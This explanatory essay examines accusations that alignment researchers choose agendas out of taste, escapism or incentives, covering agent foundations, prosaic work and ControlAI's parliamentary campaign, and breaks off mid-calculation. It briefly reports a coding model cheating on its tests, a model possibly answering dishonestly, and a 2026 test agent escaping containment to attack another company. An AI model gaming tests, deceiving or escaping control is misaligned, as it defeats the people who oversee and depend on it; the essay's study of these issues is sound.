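# Intellectual appeal, escapism and motivated reasoning in the choice of AI alignment agendas

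## Alignment research agendas and the two sets of accusations

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers disagree about which research is worth doing, and much of that disagreement consists of remarks about motive. Critics say that theorists picked their problems because the problems are beautiful, and that mathematics spares them the unpleasantness of politics. Theorists and their supporters answer that the critics are avoiding the hard part, are attached to the way things are, or are too close to the companies that build AI. Both sets of accusations are diagnoses, meaning that they explain someone's view by their motives, tastes or incentives instead of their reasons. An object-level argument is about whether the research would work.

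### What researchers are choosing between

A standard way to train a chatbot is to have people compare its answers, then adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) gave an example where they can't. A future model that outperforms people at many tasks might help to run a business and propose a long series of actions and a large amount of computer code. The owner would like to know whether the plan breaks any laws, but it is too complicated to check. Asking the model helps only if it answers honestly, which is in doubt.

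Alignment is one part of AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that AI safety should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on privacy, bias and government policy. This wider aim matters for the accusations because someone who tells an alignment researcher to lobby Parliament is appealing to the goal of reducing harm, and alignment research is only one means to that goal.

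An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own problems and methods, and some account of how solving those problems would make AI do what people intend. The consultancy Arb Research surveyed dozens of agendas in 2025. Arb calls the survey shallow because its staff spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the agendas, but the survey is a fair guide to what researchers say they are doing.

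Most of the work is prosaic alignment, which uses current machine-learning methods and models. The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team. He considered the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as people across the board, would arrive without "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence", a phrase that AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* uses as its definition. The word refers to how AGI would be built, not how capable it would be. If larger versions of today's systems will be the dangerous ones, researchers can test safety ideas on today's systems.

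Inoculation prompting is an example from 2025. A model that misbehaves in some small way during training may become more inclined to misbehave in general. If a coding model has found a way to cheat on its tests, the trainers add a line to the training prompt that asks it to cheat. The model is then following an instruction when it cheats, so the training should do less to make it break rules elsewhere. The trainers remove the line before anyone uses the model. A small team can try this on an existing model and measure the result. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time workers are "in some sense" engaged in the broader work of nudging trained models into better behaviour, most of them at AI companies. It also lists the assumptions behind that work, such as that progress will be fairly smooth and that a model will not be a skilled deceiver at its first attempt.

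Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agents and reasoning are. Its practitioners want results that hold for any powerful AI, whatever it runs on. One current example is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which begins with a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both human beings and the AI systems we would like to have. The theory should specify what it means for two such agents to be aligned. Kosoy and her colleagues would then translate between the theory's terms and ordinary human ones, and finally derive formal requirements for a training process that produces an aligned system. The early steps don't require a language model, and the agenda may go years without a result that an outsider could recognise as progress. It is attractive because the theory would cover systems nobody has built yet.

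A moonshot agenda is one with a small chance of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds. Both theoretical and experimental agendas can qualify, and people who disagree about the odds will disagree about which ones do. Many would include agent foundations. Scientist AI is a different kind of moonshot, which aims to build a powerful model of the world that tracks its own uncertainty and has no goals. According to Arb Research's summary, supporters hope that such a system would speed up science without the dangers of an AI that acts on its own account, check the actions that less trustworthy AI systems propose, and later help people build safer ones. The gain would be enormous, but it would require getting an industry that sells AI agents to rely on something else, which is one reason to think success is unlikely.

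The political alternative tries to change what governments allow rather than the models themselves. It includes regulation that binds developers, treaties under which states would limit or forbid superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and telling lawmakers that the issue exists. ControlAI, a campaign group, informs lawmakers in order to secure the regulation and treaties. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), about three staff members began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 members of the Westminster and devolved legislatures had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or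 AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. The essay declares a conflict of interest, since its writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, so the list of signatures is more reliable than the judgment that the campaign is unusually good value.

Treaties are further off. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (Gabriel Alfour, 2026) credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of them about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Since mid-2025, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the case for a global prohibition.

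### The five charges

| Charge | What it alleges | Who makes it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegance | They choose problems they find beautiful, or trained for, and then conclude that the world needs those problems solved | Journalists; researchers who favour experiments | Agent-foundations researchers and other theorists |
| Escape from politics | Technical work saves them from awkward conversations with lawmakers and the public | Campaigners for regulation | Technical researchers of all kinds, cautious policy groups, and their funders |
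| Avoidance of hard problems | They work where progress is easy and assume that it will help | Theorists | Prosaic researchers |
| Status-quo bias and dislike of long odds | They prefer the present approach because it is the present one, and cannot stomach probable failure | Supporters of moonshot agendas | Prosaic researchers and funders |
| Deference to AI companies | They accept whatever reasoning suits the companies | Former company staff, theorists, campaigners | Researchers who work for the companies or want their goodwill |

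The elegance charge is at least a decade old. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews remarked in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* that computer science majors had convinced each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world. This complaint is usually called suspicious convergence, because what people already enjoy or do conveniently turns out to be the best way to reach some quite different goal. Aschenbrenner was also sceptical of "abstract work on decision theory", but his stated reason was that deep learning has advanced by experiment and that aligning it will probably go the same way. That is an object-level argument, and its merit doesn't depend on whether theorists enjoy mathematics.

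Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, makes the accusation of escapism. He is struck by how many respectable occupations the AI safety community offers to people who would rather not talk to politicians about human extinction. John Wentworth is the main proponent of the complaint that researchers avoid hard problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he says researchers choose problems because they are tractable, whether or not solving them matters most. He calls this streetlighting, after the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlamp because the light is there. Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of concepts, says openly that he assumes this is true and asks doubters to argue the point elsewhere.

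*What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) is about deference. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, says that alignment researchers helped the leading companies race towards AGI and almost never criticised them in public. He adds that people find it emotionally hard to consider alternatives because they want to stay inside existing networks of money and power, which is close to accusing them of status-quo bias.

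The accusers are hard to sort into supporters and opponents of theory. Alfour's main examples of escape are people who test models for dangerous abilities or study their inner workings, and both kinds of work are prosaic. A theorist and a campaigner can agree that the companies have captured the field and still think each other's work is a waste of time.

### Four mechanisms that the charges mix together

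Alfour calls what he opposes the Spectre and attributes it to several causes: fear and unease, a community that rewards overly clever plans, enthusiasm for building AGI, and the self-interest of people involved with AI companies. He also describes it as an optimisation process that has run for ten years. Like the other accusations, his combines different kinds of causes.

In motivated reasoning, an individual wants a certain conclusion and weighs the evidence with a bias towards it. The person is usually sincere. In Wentworth's version, a researcher flinches from a problem they can't see how to start on, turns within seconds to an easier one, and finds the justification afterwards.

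Taste is a preference for some kinds of problem over others, and it requires no false belief. One commenter on Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), who contributed early results to agent foundations, calls that field "only" an extremely fun one. He doubts that it has much to do with the AI systems now being developed and leaves others to decide whether it deserves funding, so he can't be accused of fooling himself. Scientists also use "taste" to mean a trained sense of which lines of work will succeed, and taste in that sense is a kind of evidence. One reviewer thought Wentworth's essay came down mostly to taste, in that Wentworth likes physics-style approaches and complains that the average researcher doesn't.

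Incentives are the rewards and penalties that other people attach to a choice, such as salary, prestige or access to computing power. They can change a person's choice without changing their beliefs. *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that commercial pressure steers idealists into safety work that companies can also use to improve their products, and that training programmes prepare them for the well-paid, prestigious jobs where this happens.

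A selection effect is a pattern in a group's views that comes from who enters, stays or gets funding. It can arise even if every member reasons well. Wentworth describes two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends some months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. If this happens a few hundred times, most of the field ends up working on easy problems. Wentworth notes that this could happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

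The mechanisms can reinforce one another, so that someone who took up a project for the salary comes to believe in it. Ngo points out that the future could go in so many ways that almost any project looks useful in some of them, and that outside incentives lead people to focus on the futures that suit them.

Ruth, an invented researcher, has a new doctorate in machine learning and two job offers. A campaign group wants her to brief members of parliament, and an AI company wants her for a team that works on methods like inoculation prompting. She joins the company and tells her friends that experiments on real models are the best chance anyone has of making AI safe.

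Ruth may have chosen company research over lobbying through motivated reasoning. Perhaps she dreads explaining human extinction to a bored stranger, so she looked for holes in the case for lobbying and reassurance in the case for company research, and she believes what she tells her friends. Or perhaps she thought the two jobs were about equally useful and took the one with experiments because she likes experiments. Or she privately suspects that lobbying would do more good, but she has debts and the company pays three times as much. Or she and her classmates all weighed the options fairly, and some of them, including Ruth, favored the company while others favored lobbying. If the company then hired from those who favored it, Ruth's choice needs no special explanation, and selection explains why a visitor to the company's offices meets so many people who agree with her.

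The four stories look the same from outside. The same would be true if Ruth had turned down both jobs for a grant in agent foundations. She might be escaping from politics into mathematics, simply enjoy proofs, want the esteem of the people who award such grants, or be one of the few who did not give up.

We can tell them apart when something changes. If Ruth is reasoning from a wish, refuting her argument should have little effect, because she will soon find another. Wentworth expects this of people who flinch. We should also expect her to hold the evidence for lobbying to a higher standard than the evidence for her own work, and psychologists have experiments that test for this kind of double standard. It might help her to write down beforehand what would change her mind, or to let someone with nothing at stake grade the evidence on both sides.

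If Ruth chose her agenda out of taste, her choice should be much steadier. She would have preferred quick experiments in any field and would probably admit it, and higher pay for lobbyists would not tempt her. There is little to correct, though a funder who thinks the field has too many people like her can recruit people who enjoy lobbying. If she chose it for money, a better offer from the campaign group should persuade her to move, perhaps without changing her opinions. The remedy then is to fund the alternatives and require people to declare their interests.

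If selection is the cause, newcomers should hold more varied views than veterans, people who left should differ from people who stayed, and few individuals should have changed their minds along the way. These predictions are about groups, so they can't be used to predict how Ruth will respond to an argument. Courses in clear thinking would achieve nothing, since nobody's thinking was at fault. The remedy would be to change hiring, admissions to training programmes, and what funders count as progress when they decide whether to renew a grant.

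Evidence for one mechanism is therefore often no evidence for another. Companies may well pay more than campaigns, but this alone does not show that anyone's judgement is biased. Biased judgement, in turn, would not settle whether the resulting view is false. Philosophers discuss that question in work on debunking arguments, which hold that a belief lacks support if its cause has no connection with its truth.

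Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the present one. He expects such people to see ways to make progress where others see none, so that they neither flinch nor drop out for lack of results. This might work if the problem is flinching and selection, but it would probably not help if the problem is pay and prestige, because companies can offer those to the new recruits too.

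## The charge that theorists follow elegance

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's campus in Mountain View. Effective altruists try to work out from evidence how to do the most good, and Matthews knew them mainly as donors to global health charities. At the conference he found them talking about AI, and several told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. In Vox he complained that the movement's ideas had come to reflect "the class position and interests" of its members, many of whom worked in technology. His remark about computer science majors and computer science research was part of this complaint.

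Robert Wiblin (2015) answered Matthews four months later in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, and one of Wiblin's readers offered a more charitable version of the charge. Computer scientists might be right that AI is dangerous but too quick to conclude that the remedy is more computer science, when it could be lobbying or a change in society's whole approach to AI. This version is harder to answer because it accepts that AI is dangerous. It would therefore still stand after Matthews (2026) withdrew his dismissal of AI risk in *The AI people have been right a lot*.

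In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner made a narrower complaint about theory. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and thought that many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. He respected Paul Christiano, but described his project at the time as trying to solve alignment with overly clever mathematical proofs. He also had doubts about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, which he compared to doing fundamental particle physics when someone is about to switch on a nuclear reactor. Interpretability researchers study real models, so his criticism was not limited to mathematics. He wanted research that addressed the central difficulty and might solve it within five years, and he liked work that started with a conceptual idea and tested it on current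 models.

His point about testing is the best support for the elegance charge. An engineer with a wrong idea about training can run the training and watch the model misbehave, but a theorist can prove a valid theorem about the wrong kind of agent and see no sign of the mistake for years. Theorists must therefore rely on judgment to pick the next problem, and mathematicians' judgment leans on elegance. Even diligent, sincere theorists can choose the wrong problems if the beautiful problems about agents are different from the ones whose solutions would make AI safe.

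Both complaints reflect the period in which they were made. David Manheim, who defends mathematical safety research, recalls that AI safety was once nearly synonymous with obscure mathematics about hypothetical agents. The success of machine learning has since drawn most of the field to experiments, so the charge now applies to only a small part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, came to think that too little time remained for that work to have much effect.

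### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, explained why it is odd for one option to be best by two different standards. In his example, Oliver concludes that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver promptly concludes that giving to the opera is best for that too.

In the simplest case, how much a theorist enjoys an alignment agenda is unrelated to how much it would reduce the danger from AI. The theorist's favourite of ten agendas then has a one in ten chance of being the most useful.

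Lewis thinks that most pairs of standards are weakly correlated. People who run fast also tend to throw far, because both depend on general fitness. Enjoyment and usefulness could be linked too, for instance if people enjoy problems with a clear structure and such problems are easier to solve. Suppose a theorist has a favourite among ten agendas, and it is three times as likely to be the most useful as each of the others. Its chance of being the most useful is then 3/12, or one in four. For an even chance, it would have to be nine times as likely as each of the others. The chance is lower on a longer list. With 40 agendas, the same threefold advantage gives the favourite a chance of 3/42, about 7%.

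A correlation between two qualities helps little in identifying the very best. The very fastest servers in tennis, for example, are not the very best players. Lewis attributes this partly to specialisation. Good runners are often good throwers, but elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. A theorist looking for the most elegant problem may likewise leave out the untidy features of real AI systems, and the danger may lie in those features. The other cause is chance, since only one agenda is the favourite while several others are nearly as promising, and any of them may turn out better for reasons unrelated to elegance.

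A theorist who misses the most useful agenda may not lose much. If enjoyment and usefulness both follow bell curves across agendas and the correlation between them is 0.5, picking the most enjoyable agenda brings, on average, half the improvement over a random pick that picking the most useful one would. The loss is much greater if one agenda is worth more than all the others together. Lewis therefore finds modest claims of usefulness far less suspicious than claims to be the most useful. It takes little luck for agent foundations to be both useful and enjoyable, but a lot for the subject someone already loved to be the most useful thing anyone could do.

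An unlikely coincidence is not enough to show bias. Eleanor has to compare the chance that the opera really is best by both standards with the chance that an opera lover would say so anyway. Among 100 theorists, each with the one-in-four chance above, about 25 have a favourite problem that really is the most useful. If all 100 would call their favourite the most useful whatever the evidence, the chance that any one of them is right stays at one in four. If 50 of the 75 who are wrong would notice and admit it, the other 25 would still make the claim, along with the 25 who are right, and the chance would rise to one in two. So it matters how readily theorists admit that their favourite problem is not the most useful one.

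Lewis suggests that one sign of bias is a person changing their mind about what matters and then carrying on exactly as before, with new reasons. Another would be if people who learned the mathematics before they heard about AI risk favoured theory much more than people who heard about AI risk first. That would mean something besides the arguments was affecting one group or the other. Expertise makes bias harder to identify, since insiders may see merits that outsiders miss.

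In two of Lewis's examples, effective altruists accepted that the far future matters most but still claimed that the best charities to give to were those for global poverty, in one case, and animal welfare, in the other. Matthews feared that the movement was neglecting these causes. Lewis admitted that he had made such arguments for global poverty himself. He could think of no good examples among people who work on the far future, and attributed this to his own bias or to a selection effect.

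He also allows that, although it is usually best to look directly for what is useful, some things are so hard to estimate that a proxy works better. Beauty could be a reasonable guide to alignment research if it tracked usefulness more closely than anyone's direct estimates did.

### What scientists pay for their preferences

Lewis's argument counts against theorists only if they have strong preferences about what they work on. Scott Stern, an economist, measured a similar preference in a 2004 study of whether companies offer scientists lower salaries when they let them pursue and publish their own research.

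Simply comparing salaries would be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong biologist could earn $100,000 at a company that lets her publish or $110,000 at one that does not, while a weaker biologist could earn $70,000 or $80,000. If the open company hires the strong biologist and the secretive company hires the weaker one, the biologist who can publish earns $20,000 more, even though either biologist would have to give up $10,000 to publish. Many scientists receive several offers before they accept a job, so Stern collected postdoctoral biologists' job offers and compared those made to the same person.

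The offers that allowed more science came with lower salaries. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers to the same person. The scientists' taste for science must have lowered salaries by more than any bonus that came with the freedom to publish. A company might pay such a bonus because letting its scientists publish gives it early access to discoveries that it can sell, and it may share the proceeds with them.

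They might have accepted lower pay because papers lead to better jobs later, in which case their taste for publishing is partly a taste for money. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much extra pay they would want to take an industry job that restricts publishing. Those who valued publishing mainly for their job prospects wanted less than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. The amounts varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay.

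So taste does affect what scientists choose, by very different amounts for different people. But neither study is about elegance. Stern's biologists gave up salary for the freedom to set and publish a research agenda, and they could have used that freedom to choose a useful one. They could also see how much salary they were giving up, because it was in the offers. A theorist who prefers beautiful problems may do less useful work as a result, and it is easy to believe that nothing is lost when nobody has estimated the loss.

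### A request for beautiful problems

One mathematician has stated the preference openly. *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a question on a forum for effective altruists, asks what might suit "a hopelessly pure mathematician". The student who posted it, a graduate researcher in graph theory and computational complexity, thinks AI safety research would be valuable but says that only elegant mathematics is motivating, and that this has little to do with what is useful. The student had studied machine learning for a semester and read about five safety papers, but neither appealed. Asked how to weigh coolness against impact, the student replies that coolness is "actually a requirement", because the work would go badly without it.

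The student shows no sign of motivated reasoning, and calls one of a former topologist's three suggestions, about simulated worlds, both the coolest and the least practical. A master's student in category theory similarly recommends a paper while admitting to being unconvinced by the argument that such work helps AI safety.

Even when everyone is honest, selection can make the field lopsided if mathematicians like this student join only if they find the work beautiful. The answers in the thread encourage this selection. They point the student to logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and they mention that Kosoy is hiring mathematicians. After a run of rejections, the student calls several of these "solid" maybes.

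The respondents disagree about how closely interest and impact go together. One expects that the student will probably have the most impact by doing whatever they find motivating within AI safety. Another expects frequent trade-offs, partly because dull but useful work attracts fewer people, which leaves more of it to do. Both could be right. Enthusiasm improves a person's work, which makes an agenda more valuable for that person to pursue. But it doesn't make the agenda itself more useful, so a funder who could hire someone else should ignore it.

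Some experimenters also find their work beautiful. A third respondent, who took a degree in pure mathematics before moving into interpretability, finds a strong aesthetic appeal in taking apart a network that someone else has trained. If enjoying a problem is a reason to doubt someone's motives for working on it, that doubt applies to some experimenters too.

### Who the early adopters were

Wiblin defends the people Matthews criticised by saying that the first to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists were if anything slow to agree. He himself was studying genetics and economics. This corrects Matthews's sentence but barely weakens the charge, because, as one reader suggested, Matthews could have written "math" or "math and philosophy" instead. Another reader pointed out that the money in computer science is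 in companies, so computer scientists who wanted profit and glory would have done better to believe in earning a fortune and giving it away.

Wiblin thinks it matters more that the belief is unpleasant. In the early days, most people who feared AI saw no clear path to a solution and thought themselves unqualified to look for one, and many became anxious and despondent. A wishful thinker seems unlikely to choose such a belief, so this is good evidence that people did not come to fear AI because they liked the idea. It is weaker evidence that they chose their remedies without wishful thinking, because someone who already expects a catastrophe has a strong motive to believe that their own skills could prevent it.

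Wiblin adds that almost everyone he knows who is especially worried about AI first expected to be useful in another cause, such as poverty or factory farming, so they did not need AI to feel that they were improving the world. This is stronger evidence against vanity as a motive than against taste, because a mathematician could feel just as useful giving to charity and still find decision theory more fun. Wiblin's acquaintances may also not be typical.

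*Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) lists Ryan Carey among those who had answered Matthews. Carey points to individual careers. Yudkowsky set out to build AI and switched to making it safe, while Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI when he began to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky's switch is half of what Lewis would hope to see, since he gave up his plan when he changed his mind but stayed with the same subject. Carey also notes that people worried about AI were rallying researchers, reporting to politicians and forecasting the technology, so research was not the only remedy they had in mind. He and Wiblin also argue that the charge would fail even if its facts were right. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether a motive can count against a view at all.

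### Manheim's case for mathematical work

Manheim's case for mathematical research does not depend on anyone enjoying it. He says many machine-learning researchers who work on safety are studying problems identified years earlier in foundational research, and he expects more such problems to come from current mathematical work.

One answer to the pure mathematician describes how theory might help in this way. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides between them. Suppose we model the judge as an algorithm that must finish in polynomial time, which roughly means that it can solve only problems a computer can solve reasonably fast. With ideal debate, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only modest memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Real judges are unreliable people, but the respondent reasons that a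 method whose idealised version can solve harder problems should, other things equal, better help them notice a model's faults.

Useful work remains here, and much of it is finding the right formal description of a messy situation. By the respondent's own account, it does not consist of solving problems that someone has already formalised. The student, however, prefers problems that can be solved without reference to how the real world works. This looks like Lewis's specialisation effect, in which the useful mathematics is close to the mathematics people enjoy but not the same.

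Manheim thinks AI may take longer to arrive than many people expect, which would give slow research a chance to pay off. This argument has weakened because AI has advanced quickly since he wrote. He also argues that policy and human oversight might keep the first AGI systems in check for a decade or two, but that methods effective on them would fail on far more capable systems. Researchers would then need better theory, and would have had some time to develop it. This argument could still hold if AI advances quickly, as long as the early systems stay in check.

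His point about resources bears most directly on the charge. He says that safety research on language models is no longer badly short of money, and that the people who would do mathematics are not equally suited to machine learning. A pure mathematics student who cannot find a beautiful problem in alignment, for example, would work on some other kind of mathematics rather than on inoculation prompting. A grant for theory therefore takes money from experimental work, but not researchers. The argument does not cover theorists who could do either kind of work well, so the question of why they chose theory remains.

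Manheim also considers mathematical work low-risk because it is among the kinds of safety research least likely to make AI more capable. A commenter who otherwise agrees with him is less sure, having kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed relevant to building more capable systems. That worry is in tension with the charge that such work has no connection with real AI.

### Curiosity as a guide

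A more radical reply is that taste is a good reason to choose a problem. *Please don't throw your mind away* (tsvibt, 2023) argues this mostly through a dialogue with a newcomer who is studying machine learning because other people think it matters, and who has stopped thinking about animal behaviour, which was fascinating. tsvibt does not object to studying machine learning, but worries that people who feel they must justify every thought by its effect on AI risk will stop following their curiosity, and will then think less well about everything, including AI.

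According to Tsvi, a person's senses of taste, interest, fun and elegance hold information about what is worth thinking about that neither the person nor their advisers could put into words. Programmers' sense of beautiful code works this way. Play also gives people practice in finding good questions, and those who study only what others recommend get little of it. This skill matters most in a field that has not yet agreed on its problems and methods. People who follow their own curiosity will also explore different things, so the field as a whole will explore a wider range of ideas.

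Some readers recognised the experience. One said they had their best ideas when they felt the least guilt and obligation. At other times they would ask within seconds whether a new idea would have any impact, decide that it probably wouldn't, and drop it, although even good ideas look unpromising at first. These reports deserve some weight, but people whose play led nowhere had less reason to write in.

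Another reader shared Lewis's suspicion, finding it "awfully convenient" that the fun in the essay was so often mathematics and physics, when most people, even very technical ones, play by drawing, dancing or doing sport. Tsvi answers that the essay is about playful thinking, which is narrower than fun, and that it does not recommend mathematics as useful for alignment. The reply is fair, but it limits how far theorists can rely on the essay. The essay defends a mathematician's right to follow a beautiful problem, but it cannot show that the problem is the one the world most needs solved.

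Programmers' taste is reliable because they have seen ugly code break or become impossible to modify a year later, and have learned to anticipate these problems. Mathematicians have similarly trained theirs by seeing which ideas lead to more mathematics. Whether this taste also picks out ideas that make AI safe depends on how much those ideas have in common with the ones that lead to more mathematics. Aschenbrenner complained that theorists get too little feedback from real systems to find out. If Manheim is right that machine-learning researchers are now working on problems that theorists found first, the theorists' taste has had some successes, but a fair count would also include the beautiful problems that led nowhere.

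## The charge that technical work is an escape from politics

Gabriel Alfour thinks technical work attracts people because it lets them avoid politics. His charge therefore covers even people who find their problems tedious, while the elegance charge applies only to those who enjoy them. He thinks the obvious response to a risk of human extinction is to tell lawmakers and the public about it and ask for laws that would prevent it. He says most lawmakers who speak with his campaign group, ControlAI, have never heard of superintelligence. In his February 2026 essay, he asks why people who had believed in the danger for a decade had not told lawmakers about it.

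### Alfour's list of coincidences

Alfour lists occupations that let different kinds of people who worry about extinction avoid the subject. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an AI company that emphasises safety. A programmer can join an AI company's safety team or, if that seems compromising, an organisation that runs evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities. Someone who likes policy can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to policymakers, and a philanthropist can fund any of this. Alfour sarcastically calls these coincidences. He grants that each choice is defensible on its own, but thinks that together they form a pattern of avoidance.

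The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because people usually respond to a problem with the skills they have, and that alone would produce most of Alfour's list. People who worry about climate change do the same. Engineers design wind turbines, investors buy shares in wind companies, and economists write about carbon taxes, but few would conclude that the engineers are afraid of politicians.

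The policy specialists are the exception. They had already chosen to talk to officials, so a lack of skill or interest can't explain why they left out extinction. Alfour describes the reason they did have. He says many experts warned ControlAI that extinction was too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking foolish, and some recommended current issues instead. ControlAI had begun with short campaigns on subjects such as deepfakes and the EU's AI Act, partly to get funding, and Alfour says he has felt the temptation to focus on such issues himself. He thinks people who give in to it feel professional and sophisticated rather than afraid.

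### What lawmakers did when someone asked

ControlAI tested the experts' forecast. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its statement, which mentions the risk of extinction in its first sentence.

A commenter on the essay was unimpressed, counting only 35 of the 112 in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were peers or members of the devolved legislatures. He compared this with an early day motion from the same month about the dangers of AI chatbots, which had 33 signatures. Early day motions let MPs formally record an opinion and rarely lead to a debate. Perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign most things that are critical of AI. He also looked up five of the 35 at random. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence, and for the others he found nothing, or remarks on topics like deepfakes and data centres. The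 speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo, an evaluations organisation, so the campaign had benefited from work that Alfour considers an escape.

The two men were partly defending different claims, and both made sound points. Alfour had shown that some MPs will sign a warning about extinction, which the experts had doubted. The commenter replied that Alfour was also accusing everyone who works on evaluations of choosing an inferior approach, and that this accusation needs evidence that his own approach works better. The experts' mistake is some evidence of avoidance, since fear of embarrassment would lead people to overestimate how badly a meeting will go, but people who are merely cautious make the same mistake. Whether the experts changed their advice after the MPs signed would be better evidence.

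Alfour also argues on moral grounds that people who work in AI policy and believe AI could kill everyone are being dishonest if they don't make this clear, whether or not candour is effective. If he is right, the think tanks are at fault even if their strategy works. The argument applies much less to an interpretability researcher who never briefs a policymaker and so has no occasion to leave anything out.

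By May 2026 the campaign had grown to 125 supporters, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which means about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Nearly half of the politicians who took a meeting and were not already supporters signed afterwards, although those who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more receptive than those who don't. lgonza rates ControlAI's statement as a demanding request to make of a politician and an early day motion as an easy one. The rating of the statement seems generous, because the statement asks the government to keep its existing promise to regulate.

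ControlAI then made a harder request, for a ban on developing superintelligence in the UK. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to impose one on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and it provides for prison sentences and would oblige the government to seek a global ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, and the government declined to back this one, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures.

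The commenter guessed that no MP counted an AI takeover among their five main concerns. Sobel, who also tabled the shutdown amendment and has called for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, is probably a counterexample. Another commenter predicted that briefings would be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that a law that costs companies a lot of money would require deeper persuasion. The results so far fit this prediction, with 93 Westminster signatures for regulation, a little over 70 for a ban, and no government support for the ban.

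Some of the support is also due to events. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got out of its secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, cited the attack as a reason for urgent action (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A lawmaker who signed in September may have been responding to the news as much as to a briefing.

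### Two standards for long odds

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made a more precise version of the charge before ControlAI's campaign began. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she imagines a conversation that she says resembles many real ones. Some people propose to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. Others say this sounds ambitious, and the first group replies that it is very important and might work. The first group tries for a decade and a half, then gives up. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI from being built, the first group objects that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that it would be delusional to expect that to succeed.

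Grace has no firm view on whether to slow AI down, though she leans towards yes. Her main complaint is that people put enormous effort into hugely difficult technical problems, but stop thinking about a political problem when it looks that difficult.

Judging the same odds differently for technical and political work is better evidence of avoidance than doing technical work is. Ruth, the invented researcher who chose an AI company over a campaign group, might have done so for several reasons, most of which involve no avoidance. But suppose she says that a mathematical theory of alignment has a one in fifty chance of succeeding and is well worth a career, then says the same afternoon that a treaty has a one in fifty chance and isn't worth discussing. Her skills, salary and love of experiments could explain which job she takes, but not why the same odds encourage her in one case and discourage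 her in the other. A wish for politics to be hopeless would explain that. Comparing two judgments by Ruth removes the differences between people, much as Scott Stern did when he compared job offers made to the same biologist.

The argument depends on the odds being similar. If Ruth thinks the theory has a one in fifty chance and the treaty one in ten thousand, she is consistent, and the question is where she got the second number. Grace's impression was that people had hardly thought about it. She compares them to a friend who is invited to the beach and mentions a package that is due to arrive, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing. The friend finds a new problem each time one is solved, until one suspects that the friend doesn't want to go.

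The most common objection she met was that other countries would race ahead. She examined it with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. A player who builds alone can expect

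−1 + ½(10) − ½(10) = −1,

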